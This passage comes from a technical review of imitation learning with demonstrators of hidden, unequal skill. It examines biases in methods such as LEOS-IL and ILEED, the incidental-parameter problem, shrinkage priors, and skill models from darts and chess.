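The true shares average 0.10, so on three of the bodies the error was about as large as the shares. But the order is right in every row, and the gaps between demonstrators are nearly right. On Ant, the estimated gap between the best and worst demonstrators is 0.098, and the true gap is 0.100. The ratios are wrong, however. The best demonstrator's true share is three times the worst one's, but LEOS-IL estimates it at only 1.7 times. Weighting each demonstrator's data in proportion to the estimated shares would therefore give the worst demonstrators too much influence. LEOS-IL avoids this problem by scoring each pair separately.

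The standard deviation of 0.002 that Pan and colleagues report for the error on Ant matches the spread among the six demonstrators' errors, although they describe it as the spread over the five runs. The runs varied much more. The number of poor pairs that the program labelled good had a standard deviation of 736 across runs, enough to move the average share by about 0.025.

On Ant, the program misclassified nearly 10% of pairs with five expert answers, but only about 3–4% in separate runs with one, three, seven or nine. At that lower error rate, the average share would have been off by only about 0.03. The number of answers can't explain the difference, because the answers only determine whether to reverse all the labels. Random starting values or other details of the runs must matter a great deal.

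The published errors also leave out every start that failed the check on spread.

A good policy is not evidence that the estimates of individual skill are right, because large errors in the shares did not lead to bad policies. In the low test on Ant, the policy earned 6,050 with two demonstrators, when the average error was 0.140, and 6,147 with eight, when the error was 0.023. Pan and colleagues also found that giving the program the true shares made little difference to the rewards. The later practice stage corrected most of the wrong labels, but it relied on the user to supply the true average share.

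### Why close skills caused a shift

LEOS-IL scores a pair by who is likely to have produced it. In the low test, the best demonstrator supplied 25% of the good pairs and 15.7% of the poor ones. The program labels a pair good if its score is above 0.5. With six demonstrators who supply equal amounts of data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of one in six (16.7%) for each demonstrator.

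A typical poor pair is therefore only one percentage point from the dividing line, while a good pair is more than eight points from it. Small errors in the network's predictions will push many poor pairs over the line but very few good ones. In the wide test, the best demonstrator supplied 30% of the good pairs and 3.3% of the poor ones, so both kinds were about 13 points from the line.

This also explains why everyone's estimate rose by a similar amount. If the program labels a fraction q of the poor pairs good and misses none of the good ones, its estimate for someone with a true share α is

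α + (1 − α)q

On Ant, q was 10.7%. The formula gives 0.152 for the worst demonstrator and 0.241 for the best, close to the actual estimates of 0.148 and 0.246. Poor pairs made up 85% to 95% of each demonstrator's data, so the mistakes raised all the shares almost equally.

The overall level of the skill estimates also depends on the proportion of good pairs that the user assumes. In the low test on Ant, the 40% setting described earlier would have put every demonstrator's estimated skill at zero.

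### When the majority is wrong

All these models infer skill largely from agreement with other people. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It models paid workers who compare pairs of items, and jointly estimates a reward for each item and a β for each worker, assuming that workers choose by the Boltzmann rule.

In this model, β runs from −1 to 1. A worker with β = 1 is reliable, one with β = 0 guesses, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse item. To update a worker's β, the program adds up the reward differences between the items the worker chose and the items they rejected. The current rewards come from everybody's answers, so β rises when a worker agrees with the others.

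This works well when mistakes are independent, but it fails when most people make the same one. Suppose five people each pass ten forks. One always takes the right turn, and the other four always take the wrong one. Under ILEED's guessing rule, the records have a probability of 0.5¹⁰ if the four are treated as experts and the fifth as a guesser. Under the true policy, the fifth is the expert and the four are treated as guessers, so the probability is 0.5⁴⁰. The records are therefore about a billion times as probable under the false explanation as under the true one.

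More data makes this worse. With twenty forks, the ratio is about a billion billion.

Shejole and colleagues' model could even give the lone expert a negative β. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and all the β's would instead make the expert reliable and the other four adversarial, with exactly the same likelihood. Shejole and colleagues centre the rewards and give them a standard size, which fixes the scale but not the sign. The sign has to be determined some other way, such as by a prior that favours positive β's, but that would make the explanation in which the majority is reliable more probable.

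### When people do not meet the same situations

Suppose only Lou ever reaches a certain fork, and Lou goes left seven times out of ten. ILEED can't determine from these choices whether Lou is perfectly following a mixed policy or often failing to follow a policy of always going left. Lou's choices at other forks may resolve this if Lou's skill is the same in every state, but they may not if it varies by state.

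Shejole and colleagues' guarantees assume that the worker and both items in each comparison are drawn uniformly at random, so different workers' comparisons overlap a lot. Demonstrations from people controlling a robot may overlap much less, which is why Pan and colleagues expect ILEED's estimates to be biased. They argue that LEOS-IL does not need each person to cover every state.

LEOS-IL could still give equally skilled demonstrators very different estimates. Suppose Fay and Gus are equally skilled, but Fay always works at the left bench and Gus at the right, so the bench identifies the person. If Fay starts with the higher guessed share, the network will score everything at the left bench as good and everything at the right bench as poor. Fay's estimated share will become 100% and Gus's 0%, which easily passes the check on spread. Pan and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this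 problem, because all six demonstrators' pairs came from the same two policies.

### When the policy learns people's quirks

A flexible policy can make bad demonstrators look skilled by learning to predict their mistakes. In a continuous task, the robot may never be in exactly the same state twice. A large enough network could then reproduce every recorded action, including the mistakes, and the best-fitting skill estimates would rank every demonstrator as an expert.

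Tangkaratt and colleagues saw signs of such memorisation in ordinary cloning. On Ant and Walker2d, the cloned policy did well early in training but much worse later. They suggest that the network first learned the experts' regular behaviour and later memorised the amateurs' irregular behaviour. If the same happened in a model with skill parameters, the amateurs' estimated skill would rise as training continued.

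One remedy would be to fit the policy on half of each person's demonstrations and the skills on the other half, since memorising one mistake doesn't help to predict a new one. This would not work for consistent habits. ILEED's program for Robomimic uses a network whose predictions depend on earlier movements, so after a slow operator's first movements it could correctly predict more slow ones. The operator's skill would then look high even on new demonstrations.

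Parameter recovery usually can't expose such problems, because the simulated demonstrators differ only in ways that the model allows for. In their study of pedestrians and drivers, Kim and colleagues simulated people from their fitted model and re-estimated the individual measures. For one measure, the original and re-estimated values had a rank correlation of 0.83. But the researchers warn that the estimated planning depth may change when a person merely becomes more erratic near a vehicle. The simulated tests of planning budgets and throwing accuracy described earlier have a similar limitation wherever the players followed the fitted model.

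### Checks against operator grades

Robomimic's operator grades offer an independent measure of skill, and they do say something about the value of the data. When Guo and colleagues repeated Robomimic's own training procedure, the better pair's data again produced better policies than the worse pair's, with success rates of 61% and 42% on the nut task and 99% and 85% on the can task. (These are averages over three runs, and the uncertainty ranges overlap on both tasks.)

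Two papers from 2026 use the grades to test methods that score demonstrations instead of people. *RoboDrop* (2026) hid the operators' grades from its scoring program and used them only for evaluation. However, the program needs a small set of trusted demonstrations, ten per task in the paper's tests, which models of hidden skill are meant to do without.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) assigns the grades values of 1, 2 and 3 and measures the average grade left after discarding the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations. Discarding half at random would leave an average of 2, and a perfect choice would leave 2.67. For the can task, it reports averages of 1.99, 2.32, 2.37, 2.53 and 2.67. The middle three are between about 50% and 80% of the way from random to perfect, so telling good operators' demonstrations from bad ones is possible but not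 easy.

There seems to be no published comparison of these grades with jointly fitted skill values. It would be easy to make, because ILEED already fits a value for each of the six operators, but Beliaev and colleagues reported only how often the policies succeeded. A random ranking has only a 1 in 90 chance of putting the two better operators first, the two okay ones next and the two worse ones last, so a match would be informative even with six operators. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the worse operators on the nut task were mostly slow, and ILEED's skill value measures how erratic people are, not how fast.

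## What happens with few demonstrations per person

Each of Robomimic's six operators demonstrated the nut task 50 times. A project that recruits volunteers online might instead get five demonstrations from each of a thousand people. That would be far more data in total but much less about each person, and there would be at least one skill number to estimate for each of them.

### How well 20 choices measure skill

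In the easiest case, the program already knows the value of every action, as in the calibration tests described earlier, and has to estimate only a person's β. Suppose someone who follows the Boltzmann rule makes n choices between two actions whose values differ by 1. If this person picks the better action with probability p, the standard error of the estimated β (the typical size of its error) is about

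1/√(n·p(1 − p))

| True β | Better action picked | Standard error, 20 choices | Standard error, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.47 |

After 20 choices, a person with a true β of 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so halving it takes four times as many. The error is larger in absolute terms for the more skilled person, but smaller as a proportion of β (35% against 50%).

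Other gaps between the two values can be more informative. If the gap is very small, everyone seems to choose at random, and if it is very large, everyone seems to choose perfectly. The gap is most informative when the person picks the better action about 92% of the time. Even then, the standard error of the estimate of β is about 1.5β/√n, which is 34% of β after 20 choices. Reducing it to 10% takes about 230 choices.

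Ranking people is easier, but 20 choices are often too few for that too. If one person has a β of 1 and another has 1.5, and each makes 20 choices with a gap of 1, the less skilled person gets more right about 20% of the time, and they tie about 12% of the time. With 100 choices each, the less skilled person gets more right about 6% of the time.

### Perfect records

A person with β = 3 makes no mistakes in 20 such choices 38% of the time. After a perfect record, every increase in β makes the record more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. In practice, the program stops at some large number that depends mainly on how long it ran.

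Suppose the program stops at a skill estimate of 10, then uses it to infer an unknown reward from the same person's choices in a new task. If the person once mistakenly chooses an action that is worse by 1, the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.005%. The program will then treat the choice as almost conclusive evidence that the worse action is better.

ILEED's skill values can't exceed 1, but a perfect record can similarly make its estimate too high. Suppose someone at a fork with two turns follows the policy 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. They turn correctly 95% of the time, so they have a 36% chance of making 20 correct turns in a row. If they do, the best-fitting skill is 1, although their true skill is 0.9.

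The method in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) has this weakness. It calculates one set of action values for everyone from a description of the task, then fits each person's choice sensitivity (a number like β) by maximum likelihood, using only that person's record. The fit does not pull extreme estimates towards what is normal for the group.

### Why adding people may not help

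Even demonstrations from a thousand people may not determine the shared reward accurately when each person's skill remains uncertain. In 1948, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that estimates of a shared quantity can have this kind of problem.

In a version of their example, we weigh thousands of parcels twice each on the same scale to estimate the variance of the scale's errors. We don't know the parcels' true weights, so maximum likelihood estimates each one as the average of its two readings. If the readings are 100 and 104, the average is 102 and both readings appear to be off by 2. But the true weight might be 99, and the two readings, taken together, are always at least as close to their own average as to the true weight. As we weigh more parcels, the estimated variance therefore approaches half its true value. With 20 readings per parcel, it would approach 95%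 of the true value.

More parcels don't help because each one adds a new unknown weight along with its two readings. Statisticians call such unknowns incidental parameters. In imitation learning, each new demonstrator likewise adds a new skill parameter, and the shared reward or policy corresponds to the scale's variance.

The error can be much worse than a factor of two. Suppose the right turn is worth 1 point more than the wrong one at fork A, and 2 points more at fork B. A huge number of people pass each fork once, all with β = 1. The program is given the right turns and the gap at A, but it has to estimate the gap at B and a separate β for each person.

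About 64% of the people turn correctly at both forks. Their best-fitting β is infinite whatever the gap at B, so their choices give no information about the gap. The 3% who are wrong at both forks give none either, because their best-fitting β is 0 whatever the gap. The estimate of the gap therefore comes from the 24% who are right only at B and the 9% who are right only at A.

If the gap at B is enormous, someone with a β just above 0 guesses at A but almost always turns correctly at B. The record of a person who is right only at B then has a probability of nearly 1/2. People who are right only at A fit best as pure guessers, which gives their records a probability of 1/4 however far the gap at B grows beyond 1. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with the gap, and the estimate is infinite instead of 2, even with a million more people.

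A robot that used this reward would still take the correct turn at each fork. But if it had to choose between mistakes, it would accept any number of mistakes at forks like A to avoid a single mistake at a fork like B.

A shared policy can also be wrong. Suppose 100 people each pass an obstacle once, and either side is equally good. 70 go left and 30 go right. The correct description is that everyone is fully skilled and the policy goes left 70% of the time. But under ILEED's guessing rule, the records are about e⁴⁰ times as probable if the policy always goes left, the 70 people are fully skilled, and the other 30 are guessing. If each person had passed the obstacle many times and gone left on 70% of the passes, the policy that always goes left would fit no better than the correct one.

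The guarantees described earlier for ILEED and LEOS-IL don't cover this case. ILEED's proof applies to unlimited data from a fixed group of demonstrators, and LEOS-IL's theorem assumes the program already scores every action correctly. Neither result gives the size of the bias when a thousand people supply five demonstrations each.

### Borrowing from the group

One remedy is to give the program a prior for skill based on the whole group. Suppose β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. Someone gets 17 or 18 choices right out of 20, which gives a raw estimate of about 2 with a standard error of 0.69. The shrinkage formula weights the raw estimate by

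w = 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.69²) = 0.34

The new estimate is 1 + 0.34 × (2 − 1), or about 1.34. If the same raw estimate came from 100 choices, the weight would be 0.72 and the new estimate 1.72. (The formula treats the error as a bell curve, which is only roughly true here. Finding the most probable β directly gives 1.40 for the person with 20 choices.)

A prior also makes the infinite estimates finite. With the same prior, the most probable β after 20 right choices out of 20 is about 1.75. That is sensible for an ordinary member of the group who did unusually well, but much too low for an expert with a β of 3, and finding the rare expert is one of the main reasons for using these models. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Xu and Ji's prior is log-normal, which allows for a few people far above the rest. With a log-normal prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on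 the logarithmic scale, the estimate for the same perfect record is about 2.5.

The program usually has to estimate the group's mean and spread from the data as well. It can't do this by maximising over the mean, the spread and everyone's skill at once, because giving everyone the same skill and shrinking the spread towards zero would increase the prior density without limit.

The second remedy, integrating skill out, avoids this problem and deals with incidental parameters more directly. The program averages the probability of each person's record over all possible values of β, weighting each value by how common it is in the group, instead of choosing the best β for that person. It then fits only the shared reward and the group's distribution of β, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of people.

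This works well at the two forks. 73% of people turn correctly at A and 88% at B. If skill varied between people, those who were right at A would be right at B more often than the others. But 64% are right at both, which is 73% of 88%, so the program can infer that everyone has about the same β. The success rate at A then gives β = 1, and the rate at B gives the correct gap of 2. The answer could still be wrong if the assumed shape of the distribution is badly wrong.

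Integrating out the β's can take a lot of computation. *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model* (LaMar, 2017) introduced a way to measure students' ability from their actions in a task, using a separate β for each student. As Xu and Ji explain, this method assumes that β follows a log-normal distribution and approximates the average using a limited set of β values, but it has to solve the whole task again for each value. Xu and Ji's method is faster because everyone shares one set of action values, so it doesn't have to solve the task again for each β. It estimates a single β for each person, with a prior that keeps the estimate from becoming infinite. Since it doesn't integrate the β's out, however, it may not remove all of the bias in the shared values.

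A third remedy is to estimate less about each person. Beliaev and colleagues' chess experiment used one skill value for each fifth of the players, which left plenty of data per value but ignored skill differences between players in the same fifth. When people supply only a few demonstrations, a single skill number per person is also safer than ILEED's state-dependent version, because there is more data for each estimated value.

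### Darts players and rarely used targets

Shrinkage has improved predictions for real people. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (Haugh and Wang, 2024) analysed the throws of the top 16 players in the 2019 season. The data include which part of the board the player was aiming at, so Haugh and Wang did not have to infer it.

The amount of data per player varied between targets. The 16 players threw 117,600 darts at the treble 20, or about 7,350 each, but only 312 at the double 14, or about 20 each. Players hit doubles about 40% of the time. At that rate, the standard error of a player's estimated hit rate is 0.6 percentage points after 7,350 throws and 11 points after 20.

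Haugh and Wang's method in effect adds imaginary throws to each player's record, in proportions typical of the group. The estimated probability of outcome k is

(zₖ + αₖ)/(n + A)

where zₖ counts the player's real throws with that outcome, n is the player's total, αₖ is the number of imaginary throws with that outcome, and A is their total. The program chooses the α's by maximum likelihood after integrating out the players' individual probabilities.

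For example, suppose the method adds 60 imaginary throws, 24 of them hits. A player who hit the target with 12 of 20 real throws would have a raw rate of 60% and an adjusted rate of 45%. The same 60 throws would barely change a rate based on 7,350 real throws, and Haugh and Wang did find minimal shrinkage at the treble 20.

They also tried a version that uses data from the same player's other targets instead of data from other players. A program that estimates state-dependent skill can likewise judge someone's skill in a situation they have rarely faced by looking at how other people do there or at how that person does elsewhere.

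Haugh and Wang fitted the models to 80% of the throws and predicted the rest, averaging over 20 random splits. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. The table shows the average for doubles, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One accuracy pattern for the whole board | 0.6672 |
| One pattern for all doubles | 0.6658 |
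| Separate targets, borrowing from the player's other targets | 0.6618 |
| Separate targets, borrowing from other players | 0.6613 |

The differences are small partly because useful scores span a narrow range. For a typical player aiming at the double 20, even a perfect forecast would score about 0.658, because nobody can predict where an individual dart will land, and giving all seven outcomes the same probability would score 0.857. Haugh and Wang also calculated that if the model that borrows from other players is correct, planning with one of the simpler models could lower some players' chance of winning a long match by as much as 10%.

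The two simpler models pool a player's doubles completely, so the comparison shows that partial pooling beats complete pooling. Haugh and Wang left out a model with no pooling, which would estimate each target separately, because it would have done extremely badly. Some players had recorded only three or four of the seven possible outcomes at the double 14, and such a model gives almost no probability to the others.

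The players threw only 232 darts in total at the doubles 11, 13, 15 and 17. That was too few to fit a full throwing model, even when shrinkage supplemented each player's data with data from the others.

### Rating a chess player from one match

Chess provides another case where the program knows how good each action is, at least approximately, because a strong chess engine can evaluate every legal move. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used these evaluations to describe skill with two numbers, sensitivity s and consistency c. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, in pawns adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player is, then

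y = exp(−(δ/s)ᶜ) and P(move) = P(best move)^(1/y)

A player with a smaller s notices smaller differences, and a player with a larger c more reliably avoids clearly bad moves.

For example, suppose there are only two moves and s = 0.1. If the second move is worse by 0.1, the player chooses it 33% of the time whatever the value of c. If it is worse by 0.9, the player chooses it 11% of the time when c = 0.5 but about 0.1% of the time when c = 1. A single β can't represent two players who judge small differences equally well but blunder at different rates.

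Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to groups of games by players with similar ratings, rather than to individuals. Each group had at least 5,000 positions. Even with this much data, they simplified the model further. Consistency varied little between the groups, so they set it by a straight-line rule and refitted only the sensitivity.

They also rejected maximum likelihood, because the fitted model badly mispredicted how often players found the best move and their average loss. Instead, they matched the percentiles of the predicted and actual choices. The standard errors at the start of this section assume that the Boltzmann rule is exactly right, so real estimates can have larger errors.

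Regan and Biswas did apply the model to individuals in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*. They fitted s and c to each player's moves in world championship matches and converted the result to the Elo scale. The ranges in the table extend two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Player and match | Moves | Official rating | Estimated rating | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
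| Anand, 2012 | 249 | 2,791 | 2,987 | 2,795–3,180 |
| Kramnik, 2008 | 274 | 2,772 | 2,534 | 2,246–2,821 |
| Karpov, 1978 | 1,141 | 2,725 | 2,668 | 2,551–2,785 |
| All players and matches | 21,397 | 2,730 | 2,728 | 2,699–2,756 |

The estimate from all the moves together is very close to the official average. But for Kramnik in 2008, the range extends from just above 2,200, the usual threshold for a master, to world championship level. This is a lot of uncertainty after 274 moves, even with an engine's evaluation of the alternatives to each one.

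Shrinkage would help here. Suppose players' true strength in a match differs from their official rating with a standard deviation of 50 points. Kramnik's estimate has a standard error of about 144, so it would get a weight of 0.11, and the combined estimate would be 2,746.

The number of moves also overstates the amount of evidence, because consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Regan and Biswas suggest multiplying the standard error of the average loss by 1.4 to allow for this and for flaws in the model, which is equivalent to having half as many moves. Robot demonstrations probably have this problem to a greater degree. An operator who drags the nut along the table may supply a hundred nearly identical actions that reflect one decision.

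### Puzzles and an educational game

LaMar tested the β-based measure of ability on students who played an educational game. Its estimates correlated more strongly with the students' scores on a later test than estimates based only on the outcomes of their games. This is encouraging for small samples, since a single game has many actions but only one outcome.

Xu and Ji compared their version with LaMar's published results on peg solitaire, a puzzle in which each move removes a peg from the board. They simulated 200 students with known β's and measured the typical error in the logarithm of β. On the smallest board, where a solution takes 5 moves, the error was 0.37 for their method and 0.54 for LaMar's, so the estimates of β were typically off by factors of about 1.4 and 1.7. On a board with an 11-move solution, the errors were 0.10 and 0.40, or factors of about 1.1 and 1.5.

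It is not entirely clear how much data this took. Xu and Ji write that each student played 50 games on each of the four boards, which would make 40,000 games, but they give the total as 4,000, which would be only five games per student on each board. The small errors suggest that 50 is right. They did not test how accuracy changes with the number of games. Longer games did not guarantee better estimates. On a larger board with a 14-move solution, the error rose to 0.62, a factor of about 1.9.

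They had much less data from real players, which came from logs of *Wake: Tales from the Aqualab*, a science game. They gave each episode of play its own β. After they removed steps that hardly changed the player's reward, the 1,133 episodes averaged 7.5 steps each. If every step were a choice between two actions with values 1 apart, a β estimate of 1.5 would have a standard error of about 0.95.

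Even so, the estimated β's had a correlation of 0.58 with the total reward for the episode. They averaged 2.34 in episodes where the player completed a whole job and 1.18 in those where the player completed nothing. The estimates contain some information about performance, but the test is not independent, because the same actions produced both the β and the reward. Length may also contribute to the correlation. A long run of good choices earns more reward than a short one, and it also provides more evidence against the prior, which moves the estimate further from the group's average.

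### Assuming a less rational demonstrator

In the experiment from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described earlier, a program given few demonstrations did best when it assumed a β lower than the true value. The researchers used 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learned policy gave to the best action.

A low β makes each recorded choice count for less, so the estimated reward stays closer to the prior. With one demonstration, this limits how much a few accidental choices can distort the estimate. Shrinkage gives the same protection when someone's raw β is too high, because it lowers that β. But it raises the β of anyone below the group's average, which makes their choices count for more.

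The experiment used one demonstrator at a time, and the researchers set β by hand. They suggest estimating β together with the reward as future work, so it is still unknown whether the same advantage appears when a program fits many β's at once.

### Learning a chess player's habits from 20 games

The most impressive results with little data per person come from predicting individual chess players' moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from Maia-2, a neural network that predicts the moves of typical players at 11 levels of strength. Earlier researchers had adapted a similar network to each player by retraining it on that player's games. This method needed about 5,000 games per player, and retraining on 1,000 games made the predictions worse.

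The new system, Maia4All, has a shared network and a list of numbers for each player. In the first stage of training, the network learns from players with long records, called prototypes, who represent all levels of strength. In the second, the system finds the prototypes whose moves look most similar to a new player's. It uses a weighted average of their lists as a starting point for the new player's list, then adjusts that list to fit the available games while keeping the shared network fixed.

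The table shows how often each version predicted a new player's move correctly.

| Version | 20 games (%) | 500 games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, by level of strength | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Maia-2 adjusted to the player, no prototypes | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Maia4All, starting from level of strength | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2 | 53.7 |

With 20 games per player, Maia4All predicted moves with accuracy 1.8 percentage points higher than Maia-2. That gain is useful because people don't always make the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model would often be wrong. Starting from similar players worked better than starting from the average for the player's strength, especially with little data, as expected from a good prior.

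Keeping the shared network fixed, which leaves fewer parameters to adjust, also helped when a player had few games. Adjusting the network as well lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 53.0% with 20 games, but raised it from 53.7% to 54.0% with 500.

But Maia4All learns from far more than 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) notes that each prototype needs about 2,500 games. One test by Tang and colleagues used 1,100 prototypes, or about 2.75 million games at that rate. If every volunteer in a robotics project supplies five demonstrations, the project has no prototypes to learn from.

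Maia4All also differs in its goal, which is to predict what a player will do, mistakes included, rather than to separate a good shared policy from individual errors. Its lists of numbers mix skill with style. Given about 20 games from one of the 1,100 players, it identified the player 89% of the time, so a short record can contain a lot of information about a person. Much of that information may concern style, which a single skill number would leave out or count as error.

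### How much data the imitation studies used

The main tests of hidden-skill models had few demonstrators and, in most cases, plenty of data from each.

| Experiment | Demonstrators | Data from each |
|---|---|---|
| VILD, simulated bodies | 10 programs | about 1,000 actions |
| ILEED, comparison with its demonstrators | 10 programs | about 100 actions |
| ILEED, three rooms | 3 programs | about 3,300 actions |
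| ILEED, nut task | 2 to 6 people | 50 demonstrations |
| IRLEED, gridworld | 5 programs | 40 demonstrations |
| LEOS-IL, simulated bodies | 6 programs | 5,000 actions |
| Ghosal and colleagues, known rewards | 7 people | 25 demonstrations |

The ILEED test with about 100 actions per demonstrator comes closest to testing scarce data, but Beliaev and colleagues scored only the policies in that test, so it doesn't show how accurate the skill estimates were. Ghosal and colleagues had little data from each person, but they fitted β using known rewards.

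None of these experiments had more than ten demonstrators, so they could not reveal an error that persists as the number of people grows. Researchers could easily check for one in simulation by dividing 6,000 actions among 6, 60 and then 600 demonstrators with the same range of skills. Each time, they would fit the shared policy twice, first with a separate skill value for each person and then with skill integrated out. If incidental parameters are a serious problem for imitation learning, the first method should do increasingly worse than the second as the number of actions per person falls.
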